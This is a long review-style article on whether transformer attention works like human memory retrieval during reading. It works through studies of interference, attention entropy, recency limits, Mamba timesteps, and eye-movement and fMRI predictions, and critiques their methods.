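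One of the main differences between readers and transformers is that readers look at words one at a time, while a transformer processes them in parallel. This difference matters less for memory retrieval, because the leading theory of sentence memory holds that people also search their memory in parallel.

### How similar words interfere

Julie Van Dyke and Richard Lewis proposed cue-based retrieval as an account of sentence comprehension in 2003, and Lewis and Shravan Vasishth turned it into a computer model in 2005. In this account, people can keep only one to three items in the focus of attention and have to retrieve everything else from memory. The current word supplies the retrieval cues. For example, the verb *was complaining* provides cues for a noun that is a subject and refers to something animate. Memory compares these cues with the features of all stored items at once and returns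 the best match. In the 2005 model, a reader makes only one or two retrievals per word, and stored items fade with time.

Retrieval gets harder when other items match some of the same cues, an effect known as interference. As Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025) explain in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, Van Dyke showed this in 2002 with two versions of a sentence about a resident who was complaining. The first described the resident as someone "who was living near the dangerous warehouse", and the second as someone "who said that the warehouse was dangerous". *Warehouse* is a subject only in the second version, so it matches one of the verb's cues only there. Readers took longer over *was complaining* in that version. Distance can't explain the difference, because seven words separate *resident* from its verb in both versions.

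Interference can also make reading faster. Readers usually slow down at a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet are on the table". They slow down less in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", although the error is the same. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, explain this with two retrieval cues from *are*, one for a subject and one for a plural. *Key* matches the first cue and *cabinets* matches the second, so readers sometimes retrieve *cabinets* by mistake, miss the error and spend no time repairing it. *Cabinet* matches neither cue, so readers retrieve *key* and notice that the verb is wrong.

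### Queries as cues, keys as features

*Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (Ryu and Lewis, 2021) compares memory retrieval to transformer attention. The query vector for *are* corresponds to the retrieval cues, the key vectors for *key* and *cabinets* correspond to the features of the stored nouns, and the value vectors correspond to the retrieved content.

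The transformer has one clear advantage as a theory over earlier models of cue-based retrieval, which is that it learns its queries and keys by predicting the next word. The earlier models relied on a short list of features that researchers chose by hand, such as "subject" and "singular". That works for agreement but not for meaning, since a verb like *cut* would need a cue such as "able to cut", and there is no principled way to list all such cues.

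The parallel is weaker in two other ways. A reader who retrieves *cabinets* by mistake retrieves one noun, while a transformer always blends the values of all the tokens. Timkey and Linzen handle this by treating the weights as probabilities, so a weight of 0.3 on *cabinets* would mean readers retrieve it 30 percent of the time. The number of retrievals also differs. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so if each head performs a retrieval, the model makes 144 per word instead of one or two.

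Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested the roles of keys and values by swapping them between prompts. They started from Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson's 1973 encoding specificity principle, which holds that people remember something to the extent that the cues at retrieval overlap with those present when they stored it. They used pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different correct answers, and tested open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters.

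When Dinh and colleagues swapped only the values, the models gave the other prompt's answer in 50 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. When they swapped only the keys, accuracy was about 30 to 40 percent, but the models did not switch to the other prompt's answer. The researchers compare this with having a word on the tip of your tongue, when the content is in memory but the search fails. Swapping both produced the other prompt's answer every time.

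These results fit the proposed roles, but most of them follow from how attention works. A head passes on only the values, so swapping them should change the content of the answer. Swapping both keys and values leaves the model with almost no information from the original prompt. The experiment included no human data, so it supports the description of attention as a lookup by content, but not the claim that people look up words in the same way.

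### Diffuse attention and slow reading

Ryu and Lewis used agreement errors as evidence about people. They identified heads in GPT-2 that link verbs to their subjects, and found that attention was more diffuse when the sentence contained a similar distractor. The verb's surprisal also fell when the distractor matched it in number, in line with people's faster reading in such cases. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) applies the approach across languages but uses attention weights from BERT-style models. These models also process the words after the verb, so their weights are a less natural model of the memory of a reader who has only just reached it.

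Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, adapted the measure of diffuseness to ordinary text. They leave out the attention that token *i* gives to itself, rescale the weights on the earlier tokens so that they add up to 1, and calculate the normalised attention entropy (NAE):

$$\text{NAE}_i = -\frac{1}{\log_2(i-1)} \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

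Here *p* is the rescaled weight on an earlier token. (The paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which the result would be negative.) Dividing by the logarithm keeps the score between 0 and 1 however many tokens come before. If *are* in "The key to the cabinets are" gives a weight of 0.80 to *key* and 0.05 to each of the other four earlier words, its NAE is 0.48. If *key* and *cabinets* get 0.425 each and the other three words stay at 0.05, the NAE rises to 0.73. If all five words get equal weight, the NAE is 1.

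NAE is the same whichever noun gets the weight. If *cabinets* had the 0.80 instead of *key*, the score would still be 0.48, although the retrieval would be wrong. A high score also doesn't always go with slow reading, since competition between two nouns slows readers in Van Dyke's sentences but speeds them up at *are* after *cabinets*. NAE can therefore be only part of an explanation of reading times. Ryu and Lewis relied on surprisal to explain the faster reading.

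Oh and Schuler calculated NAE for each head in the top layer of the smallest GPT-2 and added up the values. They also tried multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, so that attention sinks with tiny value vectors would count for little, and this generally improved the predictions. Their main data came from 181 people who read ten stories by self-paced reading, pressing a key to see each new word without being able to go back. In a regression that also included word length, frequency and position in the sentence, reading times rose by 6.87 milliseconds per standard deviation of NAE, compared with 2.56 milliseconds per standard deviation of GPT-2's surprisal.

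NAE had no significant effect on reading time in the Dundee corpus of eye movements. A second measure, which adds up how much the attention weight on each token changes from one word to the next, had a small but significant effect. It is based on the theory that shifting attention takes effort. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure added 1.05 milliseconds to reading time, compared with 3.81 for surprisal.

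The contrast between the two datasets could support the memory account. In self-paced reading, people can't look back and have to rely on memory, so retrieval difficulties should show more clearly. But the Dundee corpus has only ten readers, and the stories were written to include rare sentence structures, so either of these differences could also explain the contrast.

The large effect in self-paced reading, 6.87 milliseconds, may also be partly due to how words were split into tokens. Oh and Schuler added up the entropies of a split word's tokens, which raises the scores of long and rare words. Their regression controls for length and frequency but not for the number of tokens.

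### A network with one attention head

Timkey and Linzen built a model that makes exactly one retrieval per word. It is a recurrent network with a single attention head, and that head can reach only earlier words, because the current word is already in focus and needs no retrieval. They trained 15 copies on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, some only to predict the next word and others also to label each word's grammatical role. The head learned to give the subject of a verb the highest weight more often than chance would predict, although no part of the training specified where it should attend.

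They tested it on an experiment that Anna Laurinavichyute and Titus von der Malsburg published in 2022. Participants memorised a verb, read the beginning of a sentence and judged whether the verb could continue it. For example, *cuts* makes no sense after "The drawer with the handle really", because drawers don't cut. More people accepted it when *knife* replaced *handle*. Similarly, more people accepted *open* after *handles* than after *handle*. When a noun such as *knives* matched a verb in both meaning and number, the two effects added up.

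Timkey and Linzen used the subject's share of the attention to the two nouns as a stand-in for the chance that people reject the verb. The other noun lowered this share when it matched in meaning or in number, and the two effects added up, as they do in people. This is good evidence that one attention head, trained mainly to predict words, can learn both kinds of cue.

The sizes of the effects fit less well. When the second noun didn't match, people rejected the verb 75 to 90 percent of the time, but the subject's share of attention was only 0.53 to 0.56, so the head attended only slightly more to *drawer* than to *handle*. The two kinds of match affected people's judgments equally, while number match had the larger effect on the model's attention. Surprisal from the same network did show equal effects, so in this experiment it was a better guide to people's judgments than the attention weights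 were. The experiment also recorded only judgments, not reading times.

Timkey and Linzen ran the same test on the GPT-2 heads that Ryu and Lewis had chosen. One head showed interference from number but none from meaning, and another showed the reverse. Anyone who examined only the first head would conclude that meaning doesn't interfere with retrieval in GPT-2, so choosing heads by hand is a weak basis for claims about the whole model. A model with only one head avoids that problem.

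### Memory for phrases and memory for words

Theories of cue-based retrieval usually assume that people store phrases, while a transformer stores a key and a value for each token. To compare these possibilities, Yoshida and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and a Transformer Grammar, which generates a sentence's phrase structure along with its words. When a phrase ends, the Transformer Grammar condenses it into one vector, and from then on it can attend to the phrase only through that vector. In "The key to the cabinets are", the verb would attend to a single vector for the whole subject.

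They calculated the NAE of each word in both models and used it to predict self-paced reading times for the same ten stories. The regression already included word length, frequency, position, surprisal from both models, and the number of unfinished elements a reader has to keep in mind.

| Measure | Attention over phrases | Attention over words |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in log-likelihood | 96.3 | 35.2 |
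| Extra reading time per standard deviation | 2.91 ms | 1.77 ms |

The log-likelihood measures how probable the regression makes the recorded reading times. Adding both scores improved it more than adding either one alone, so each score explains some variation in reading times that the other doesn't. Attention over phrases was the better predictor at verbs, where readers have to retrieve the subject, while attention over words was better at possessive pronouns such as *her*, where they have to retrieve the person referred to. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people keep two kinds of memory, one for structure and one for words, and search both with the same procedure.

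Van Dyke's sentences give another reason to expect both kinds of memory. By the time a Transformer Grammar reaches *was complaining*, it has condensed the resident and the whole clause about the warehouse into one vector. *Warehouse* is no longer a separate item, so it can't compete with *resident*. If readers had only this kind of memory, it would be hard to explain why *warehouse* slows them down.

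The effects are small. An extra 2.91 milliseconds is less than 1 percent of the average reading time of 335 milliseconds, and the gain of 96.3 comes from more than 700,000 data points. The condensed phrases may also matter less than the main comparison suggests. Yoshida and colleagues trained a version that marked where phrases begin and end but kept every word available to attention. Its gain was 86.3 in a comparison that already included word-based attention, compared with 96.1 for the full Transformer Grammar, and the results varied a lot between training runs. Information about phrase structure seems to account for most of the advantage. The models also received the correct structure of each sentence in advance, which readers have to work out as they go, though results were similar with structures from an automatic parser.

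They also added a measure of distance to the regression, to test whether NAE was really a measure of how far back in the text readers have to reach. It wasn't, since NAE kept its effect of 2.9 milliseconds and distance added 0.3 milliseconds.

### Whether human-like limits improve the fit

A transformer keeps every token in its context intact, while people forget. If attention resembles human memory, giving it human limits should make a model behave more like a human reader. Studies usually change which tokens the model can attend to and then test whether its surprisal predicts reading times better, so they test attention only indirectly.

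Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, cut the models' context down to the last few words. The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of gaze durations, measured as the per-word gain in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000. The recurrent network has no attention.

| Model | Whole sentence so far | One preceding word |
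|---|---|---|
| English, largest GPT-2 (1.6 billion parameters) | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| English, smallest GPT-2 (117 million) | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| English, small transformer (29 million) | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| English, small recurrent network (27 million) | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Japanese, small transformer | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| Japanese, small recurrent network | 10.6 | 11.9 |

The shorter context helped the large English models most and made no difference to the small transformer. Surprisal from larger models generally fits reading times less well, so the improvement may come partly from correcting that problem rather than from imitating human memory. One preceding word is also far less than people remember. A model given only *cabinets* before *are* has lost *key*, so it cannot connect the verb with its subject. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the type of sentence structure, and suggest that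 a realistic limit would have to take syntax into account.

Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli tried a gentler limit in 2024. They changed the attention scores of trained models to favour recent tokens and reported a better fit to reading times. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, give the formula for the new score, where *s* is the ordinary score and *d* the distance in tokens:

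$$s' = \alpha e^{-\lambda d} + (1-\alpha)s$$

The best settings were α = 0.37 and λ = 82.86. With λ this large, the recency bonus is 0.37 for the current token and practically zero (about 10⁻³⁷) for the token just before it. A token one position back is therefore treated the same as one 500 positions back. The change favours the current token and, by shrinking all the other scores, spreads attention more evenly over the rest. If the formula is right, even a clear improvement would provide little evidence about gradual forgetting.

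Clark, Oh and Schuler did not generally reproduce the improvement. Using a small transformer with two layers of four heads each, they found it on some of six collections of reading times, but not overall. They also tried ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. The penalty per token varies by head, from 1/4 to 1/256. After softmax, a token ten positions back keeps 8 percent of its relative weight in the head with the largest penalty and 96 percent in the head with the smallest.

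Adding ALiBi to an already trained model made its predictions of reading times worse. When Clark, Oh and Schuler also used it during training, the model predicted reading times significantly better than the ordinary transformer, by more than 400 units of log-likelihood over all six collections. Varying the penalty across heads seems to matter, perhaps because it lets some heads track nearby words and others distant ones. However, the new model also lacked the ordinary transformer's method of encoding word positions, so the penalties were not the only difference between the two.

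Bu, Yang and colleagues compared several limits under the same conditions in *Beyond Static and Linear* (August 2026). They trained models with two or four layers on three bodies of text, ranging from 10 million to 2 billion tokens, and tested them on the same six collections. The limits included ALiBi, fixed windows of two, three or five tokens, and two methods in which forgetting depends on the words in between.

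The Forgetting Transformer learns a number between 0 and 1 for each word and multiplies the relative weight of everything earlier by that number. If the number for *cabinets* is 0.5, the relative weight on *key* falls by half. Stick-breaking attention instead starts with the nearest token and gives each one a share of the weight that is left. Suppose *cabinets* matches the query of *are* at 0.6, *key* matches it at 0.9, and the words between them don't match at all. *Cabinets* gets 0.6, and *key* gets 0.9 of the remaining 0.4, or 0.36.

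None of the limits significantly improved on the ordinary transformer in any of the six settings, and fixed windows were significantly worse in all of them. ALiBi did better than the ordinary transformer in two settings with four layers but worse in all three with two layers, although Clark, Oh and Schuler had found its advantage with two-layer models. Christian Clark co-wrote both papers, but they used different models and statistical tests. An effect that depends on such details is weak evidence for a theory of memory.

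The methods that depend on the words in between ranked first in five of the six settings. Bu and colleagues see this as tentative support for interference over fading with time, but stress that the differences were not significant. The Forgetting Transformer, which had the more consistent lead over ALiBi, is also only loosely linked to interference. In that model, *cabinets* would reduce the weight on *key* by the same amount whatever the verb's cues were, whereas in the theory interference depends on how well *cabinets* matches those cues. Stick-breaking attention is closer to the theory, since a word that matches the query better takes more weight from earlier words.

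### Whether the match requires attention

If attention captures something specific about human memory, models without it should predict human reading less well. Danny Merkx and Stefan Frank tested this in 2021 by comparing surprisal from transformers and recurrent networks. Surprisal from the transformers explained self-paced reading times and brain activity better, and they took this as support for cue-based retrieval.

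They reported no such advantage for eye movements, and Kuribayashi's results are consistent with this. In both languages, the small recurrent network predicted gaze durations about as well as a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. In English, it also did better than all the GPT-2 models when each had the whole sentence so far. Even if attention helps a model predict words, it does not reliably make those predictions a better guide to how long people look at them.

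Agreement errors don't require attention either. In *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects*, Suhas Arehalli and Tal Linzen used recurrent networks without attention to simulate six experiments on sentences like the one about the key and the cabinets. The networks reproduced the critical human behaviour in three of the six, which shows that some of these effects can arise without any search through stored words. A recurrent network's running summary may still contain some trace of the plural from *cabinets* when the network reaches the verb.

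The newest alternative is Mamba, a language model that keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each word. In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) used the timestep, a number that controls this updating. Mamba treats reading as a process in continuous time, and each layer assigns every word a timestep, the length of time for which the word acts on the memory. A longer timestep makes old content fade more and the new word enter more strongly. For example, a stored value that keeps half its strength over a timestep of 1 keeps 71 percent over a timestep of 0.5 and 25 percent over a timestep of 2.

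Yamamoto and colleagues averaged the timesteps within each layer and compared them with reading times for the ten stories that Oh and Schuler had used. In the larger of two models, the best of 64 layers explained 22 percent of the variation in reading time between words, about as much as GPT-2's surprisal (21 percent). Timesteps from 26 layers still improved the predictions after controls for word length, frequency, position and GPT-2's surprisal.

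Most of that match comes from simple properties of the text. In the smaller model, the best layer's timestep reduced the prediction error by 1.33 units when it was the only predictor, but by only 0.09 once the regression included length, frequency and position. That layer assigned shorter timesteps to words later in a story, and people tend to speed up as they get used to the task. No layer by itself explained more than 4 percent of the variation in eye movements from the OneStop dataset. Mamba also does the same amount of computation for a word whether its timestep is long or short, so the timestep is not a real duration.

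Even so, reading times for the stories that gave NAE its best result also match a quantity from a model that never looks back at earlier words. Predicting reading times in ordinary text therefore can't establish that people retrieve words by something like attention. Controlled experiments are more promising because they can change the cues while keeping the stored words the same.

In a 2006 experiment, Van Dyke and Brian McElree asked people to memorise words such as *table*, *sink* and *truck* and then read about a boat that someone either sailed or fixed. People can fix a table, sink or truck but can't sail one, and the memorised words slowed readers at *fixed* but not at *sailed*. If attention works like human retrieval, the memorised words should raise NAE much more at *fixed* than at *sailed*. Running the same sentences through Mamba and a recurrent network would show whether their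 timesteps and surprisal follow the same pattern or only attention does.

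## Predicting backward eye movements and brain activity from attention weights

When a reader's eyes jump from *complained* back to *attorney*, the jump links a word to an earlier one, as an attention weight in a decoder does. Researchers can put these backward saccades in a table with a row for each word the eyes leave and a column for each word they land on. This table has the same shape as the table of attention weights, so they can compare the two directly. Reading times give only one number per word, so researchers have to condense the weights before comparing the two measures.

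Softmax makes every word distribute a full unit of attention, whereas readers move on from most words without looking back. *Larger language models better align with the reading brain* (Nastase, 2025) states that backward saccades make up 15 to 25 percent of all saccades, which is higher than most estimates, and that their role in comprehension is not fully understood. A reader who jumps back may be looking for an earlier word or may have overshot the current one.

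### One predictor for each attention head

Gao, Ma and colleagues, in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (2025), used recordings of 52 native English speakers who read five science articles in a brain scanner while their eye movements were tracked. Together the articles had 148 sentences of about ten words each. Sentences appeared one at a time for up to eight seconds, and readers pressed a button to move on. After excluding faulty recordings, the researchers kept eye movements from 51 people and brain data from 50.

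A seven-word sentence such as "Could humans live on Mars some day?" contains 21 pairs of a word and an earlier word. The 148 sentences contain 7,388. For each pair, Gao and colleagues counted how often a reader's eyes jumped from the later word back to the earlier one. They then ran the same sentences through the models, one at a time, and took the attention weight for each pair from every head. For a layer with *H* heads, the predicted number of jumps from word *l* to word *m* is

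$$\hat{y}_{lm} = b_0 + \sum_{h=1}^{H} b_h\, a^{(h)}_{lm}$$

where *a* is the weight that head *h* gives to *m* when it processes *l*, and the *b*s are coefficients fitted to each reader. The method was ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients. Each model's score came from its best layer, as a share of a ceiling: how well the average of all readers predicts a single reader.

The models included four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. LLaMA scored higher than GPT-2, and its scores rose with size. Instruction tuning made no difference.

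An earlier paper on the same data, *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), gives exact figures. It also includes 56 people who had learned English as a second language. The table shows the share of the ceiling each model reached.

| Model | Heads per layer | Native readers | Second-language readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) | 20 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
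| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 53.0% | 62.4% |
| LLaMA 13B | 40 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| LLaMA 30B | 52 | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| LLaMA 65B | 64 | 64.1% | 70.1% |

People differ a great deal in when they look back, which limits how well any model can predict a single reader's eye movements. The average of all native readers explains only 15.6 percent of the variation in one reader's movements, and LLaMA 65B explains about 10 percent.

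Eighteen of the 29 points between GPT-2 and LLaMA 65B come from the switch from GPT-2 to LLaMA, and the two families differ in much more than size. For example, LLaMA's training data was over a hundred times larger. The 2025 paper found no significant differences among the four sizes of GPT-2, although the largest has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. The evidence that size itself matters therefore comes only from the four LLaMA models.

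In the 2023 paper, models that predicted the next word better also resembled native readers more closely. The correlation between resemblance and prediction error was −0.875 across nine models, but GPT-2 is an outlier on both measures. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of −0.58, which is not statistically significant with only eight models. The paper also projects that a model with 100 billion parameters would reach 88.8 percent of the ceiling for native readers. But a straight line through the five scores in the table, with model size on a logarithmic scale as in the paper, gives about 70 percent.

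All the models resembled second-language readers more closely than native ones. Brandl and Hollenstein found a similar pattern in reading times, with BERT matching fluent readers least. Second-language readers in the 2023 study looked back more often and more regularly, which makes them easier to predict. The scores partly allow for this, because each group has its own ceiling.

### Instruction tuning

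In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that instruction tuning slightly reduced the resemblance to native readers, from 53.0 percent to 52.5 and 51.9 percent for the two tuned versions of LLaMA 7B. In the 2025 results, the difference was no longer significant. But when a request such as "Please paraphrase this sentence:" preceded a sentence, attention within the sentence changed more in the tuned models than in the originals.

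But the participants were reading to answer ten questions after each article, not to paraphrase it, so there was little reason for instruction tuning to help. Gao and colleagues checked whether the tuned models improved relative to the untuned ones on later articles, once readers knew what kind of questions to expect, and found no improvement.

The researchers also tried a task closer to following instructions. People listened to 20 minutes of a Chinese audiobook in a scanner and then answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers predicted brain activity from the models' answers instead of their attention weights. The tuned version of a small Llama 3 model did slightly worse than the original (0.211 against 0.219), while the tuned version of a large one did slightly better (0.259 against 0.243). Neither result contradicts Zou's finding that training on exam questions improved the match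 with people reading for those questions, because general training to be helpful differs from training on the reader's own task.

### Removing "trivial patterns"

Attention in all these models tends to go to the first word of a sentence, the previous word or the current word itself. Gao and colleagues call these trivial patterns. In the 2025 study, they subtracted them from the attention weights before predicting anything, because they had not observed similar patterns in human eye movements.

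Their own earlier results suggest otherwise. In 2023 they used the three patterns alone, coded as yes or no for each word pair, to predict backward saccades. The patterns explained 4.7 percent of the variation for native readers and 8.9 percent for second-language readers, or 30 and 36 percent of the ceilings. GPT-2 large reached 35 and 40 percent with 20 attention heads, so its attention predicted where people look back only slightly better than the three patterns, which ignore what the words are. Rayner's review also suggests that simple patterns can predict much of this behavior, since most backward saccades reach only the previous word. LLaMA 65B did about twice as well as the three patterns, so its heads must carry information that the patterns lack.

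Subtracting the patterns could also exaggerate the effect of size, because smaller models rely on them more and so lose more when they are removed. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the 2025 paper, one reviewer asked for the brain analysis without the subtraction. Larger models still did better overall, but the improvement from 7 to 13 billion parameters was no longer significant. The difference between 13 and 30 billion was not significant with or without the subtraction. The subtraction can't fully explain the effect of size, though, because the 2023 eye-movement scores, for which the paper describes no subtraction, also rose with size.

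Another reviewer asked why attention to the previous word should count as trivial. Gao and colleagues answered that every model shows it, so it has no bearing on differences between models. That is a fair reason to ignore it when ranking models, but not when asking whether attention resembles reading, because a pattern that all models share with people would be part of the resemblance.

### Whether larger models gain from having more heads

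Each head adds a coefficient to the regression, and LLaMA 65B has 64 per layer where GPT-2 large has 20. Extra coefficients improve the fit even if the predictors are meaningless. With *k* predictors made of random numbers and *n* observations, the expected share of variation explained in the data used for fitting is

$$E[R^2] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

For 7,388 word pairs, this comes to 0.9 percent with 64 heads and 0.3 percent with 20. These percentages are small, but the ceiling is only 15.6 percent, so on the table's scale noise would add 5.6 points to LLaMA 65B's score and 1.7 to GPT-2 large's. It could therefore account for about 4 of the 29 points between those two models, and about 3 of the 11 between LLaMA 7B and 65B. Chance may raise the scores of real heads more than it would raise those of random numbers, because attention and backward saccades both change gradually with the distance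 between words, and two smooth patterns are more likely to match by accident.

Testing on held-out sentences removes this advantage, because unnecessary heads then tend to lower the score. The reviewers pressed for such a test through two rounds of review. Gao and colleagues first replied that ridge regression limits overfitting and that they had subtracted the scores of same-sized models with random weights. Samuel Nastase, who signed his reviews and later wrote the commentary on the paper, answered with a simulation that used only random numbers. The fit improved steadily with the number of predictors, and a ridge penalty did little to prevent this. He also pointed out that random scores vary more when there are more predictors, so subtracting one could create differences between models.

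Gao and colleagues then redid the brain analysis with held-out sentences. They fitted the regression on 133 of the 148 sentences, tested it on the other 15, and repeated this ten times. The published methods describe no such test for the eye movements, although a diagram in the paper shows one. In his commentary, Nastase writes that the effect of model size is not simply overfitting, because the tests used new material and because other studies found the effect even after reducing larger models to the same number of dimensions. His second argument relies on studies that did not use this method.

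Testing on held-out sentences also doesn't remove the advantage that larger models get from having more attention heads. If one head favours words two positions back and another favours words five positions back, a regression can combine them to reproduce how backward jumps become rarer with distance. That combination will also work on new sentences, even though it contains no information about their meaning, and a model with 64 heads can fit the curve more accurately than a model with 20. Results for reading times are consistent with this. Bensemann and colleagues averaged the heads so that every model supplied one score per word, and found that size made little difference. A fair comparison would reduce each layer to the same number of predictors before fitting the regression.

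Larger models also have more layers to choose from, and Gao and colleagues reported the result for each model's best layer. LLaMA 65B has 80 layers and GPT-2 large has 36.

### Brain activity while looking back

The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons need more oxygen, and the signal peaks about five seconds after they become active. For each point on the surface of the brain, Gao and colleagues made another table of word pairs. Each entry was the sum of the signal at the times when the reader's eyes jumped from the later word to the earlier one. They predicted these entries from the attention weights, as they had for the saccade counts.

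Most studies of this kind predict blood flow from surprisal or a model's internal vectors, so one reviewer asked what justified using attention weights instead. Gao and colleagues answered that people don't read words strictly in order. Their first participant read "Could humans live on Mars some day" in the order "humans humans Could humans on Mars on some some day". A model given the words in that order would produce nonsense, while vectors from the correct order would not line up with the brain recording. Attention weights avoid this problem because they form a table of word pairs.

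The answer explains why they wanted word pairs, but not why blood flow should rise or fall with an attention weight. Predictors for word pairs also don't have to come from attention weights. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, which uses the same recordings, also builds predictors for each pair from the internal vectors of the two words and the difference and product of those vectors.

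The same reviewer asked why the study had left out forward saccades, which are the great majority. Gao and colleagues replied that the models can attend only to earlier words, and that backward saccades may reveal more about how a reader connects words. Both reasons are sensible, but leaving out forward saccades limits the result to a small part of reading. A model could match every backward saccade without predicting which words readers skip or how long their eyes stay on a word.

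Larger LLaMA models predicted brain activity better in temporal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain, though the gains in correlation on the brain maps reach at most about 0.025. Going from 30 to 65 billion parameters improved the prediction at 1,734 points in the left hemisphere, out of about 10,000, and at 650 in the right. Going from 13 to 30 billion improved it at only 69 points, all on the left, and just missed significance (p = 0.051), but the same step had produced the largest improvement within the LLaMA family in predicting eye movements. If one underlying similarity to human reading drove both results, both kinds of prediction should improve together more closely than this.

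The reviews also show that the brain maps depended heavily on the processing. The first version placed the effect around the left insula, a region Nastase did not expect in a reading task. After the researchers reprocessed the scans and switched to held-out testing, the effect appeared in temporal and parietal regions, which are more plausible for language. The ranking of the models stayed the same, which makes it more credible.

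The brain result is weaker than it looks, partly because of timing. Gao and colleagues said in their first reply that they allowed for the delay in blood flow by adding five scans, which is only two seconds at 0.4 seconds per scan. The vision-language study used a delay of five seconds.

Another limitation is that the brain data don't independently confirm the eye-movement result, because the brain tables are built from the eye movements. If a reader never jumped from *day* to *Mars*, there is no brain signal to add up for that pair, and its entry is zero. Suppose a region is more active than usual whenever the eyes jump back, whatever the words. Its table will have high values where jumps occurred and zeros elsewhere, so any model that predicts the jumps will also predict the region's activity. To separate brain activity from the jumps themselves, researchers could use only the pairs where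 a jump took place and test whether attention weights predict the strength of the signal.

### Why surprisal from larger models fits worse

Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that surprisal from larger transformers fits reading times less well, which seems to contradict Gao's result. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues reported in 2024 that instruction tuning generally doesn't improve the fit either, though the tuned Falcon models did moderately better.

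The findings on model size can both be true because surprisal predicts how long people look at a word, while Gao's attention weights predict where they look next. A very large model has been trained on so much text that it may easily predict a rare name that a human reader wouldn't, and its surprisal will then be too low. The same model could still connect a pronoun with the right noun, which is the sort of link that might send a reader's eyes back.

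Another, less interesting explanation is that the two kinds of study use different methods. Gao's method adds a coefficient for every attention head, so larger models get more of them, whereas surprisal is one number per word whatever the model's size. Surprisal also normally comes from the last layer, while Gao and colleagues used the best one. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, a 2025 paper by Kuribayashi and colleagues, found that next-word predictions from the inner layers of large models fit human data at least as well as those from small models. If that finding holds up, large models fit poorly mostly because of their final output, and there is little conflict with Gao's result.

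One could easily test these explanations on the same 51 readers. For each LLaMA size, one could compare surprisal from the last layer, surprisal from the best layer and a fixed number of attention predictors, all on held-out articles. If larger models did better only when they supplied more heads as predictors, their advantage would be an artefact of the method.

### Models of the same size, with and without pictures

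*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) avoids the problem of size by comparing models that share an architecture. Each pair consists of a language model and a vision-language model built from it by training on images and text. Both receive the same sentences without images. In the main pairs, the two models have the same number of layers and heads, so neither benefits from having more predictors.

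The study also tests its regressions more strictly than Gao's brain analysis did. It fits each regression on four articles, tests it on the fifth, and chooses the layer without using the test article. In Gao's analysis, sentences from the same article could appear in both the fitting and the test data.

Attention from the vision-language model predicted backward saccades better in two of the three pairs, Qwen2 (p = 0.007) and DeepSeek (p = 0.002). The difference was not significant in the third pair, where the developers had changed the original language model much less. Average predictions of brain activity were nearly the same within every pair. The vision-language models had a slight advantage on sentences with more visual content, but this accounted for only 2 to 3 percent of the variation between sentences.

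These results don't establish that training on pictures makes a model's attention weights more like human reading, because the vision-language models also had a great deal of additional training that included text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens of text and images for Qwen2. Any of that training could have changed how the models connect words.

The researchers also replaced the attention weights with predictors built from the models' internal vectors and got the same pattern. The same two pairs showed a tiny advantage in predicting saccades, 0.0016 and 0.0033 in the score, and no pair showed an advantage in predicting brain activity. Any similarity between these vision-language models and readers therefore isn't confined to the models' attention weights.

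Attention weights also leave out what information a head passes on. In 2024, Sreejan Kumar, Theodore Sumers and colleagues, including Nastase, used the output of each BERT head, which combines the weights with the value vectors, to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Different heads best predicted different regions, and the heads varied along gradients related to their layer and to how far back they attended. A head's output reflects what the head does better than its weights do, because a head that puts most of its weight on a sink with a tiny value vector contributes little to the output. But it is a less direct test of attention, because the output also contains information about the words themselves, and a brain region may respond to the words however the head weighted them. According to Nastase's review, models like GPT-2 reached at most about 30 percent of the noise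 ceiling in this study.

### What a brain score measures

Much of the interest in comparing transformers with the brain goes back to a 2021 study in which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues calculated brain scores for 43 models. The largest GPT-2 scored highest, and in one dataset it explained all the variation that the noise ceiling allowed. Even untrained models did well, which some researchers took as a sign that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like.

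*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same data, focusing on an fMRI dataset in which people read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had divided the sentences at random into fitting and test sets, so the third sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the others were in the fitting set. Because brain signals change slowly, the scan for the third sentence resembles the scans for the sentences around it. A model can therefore predict it well just by giving sentences from the same passage similar vectors.

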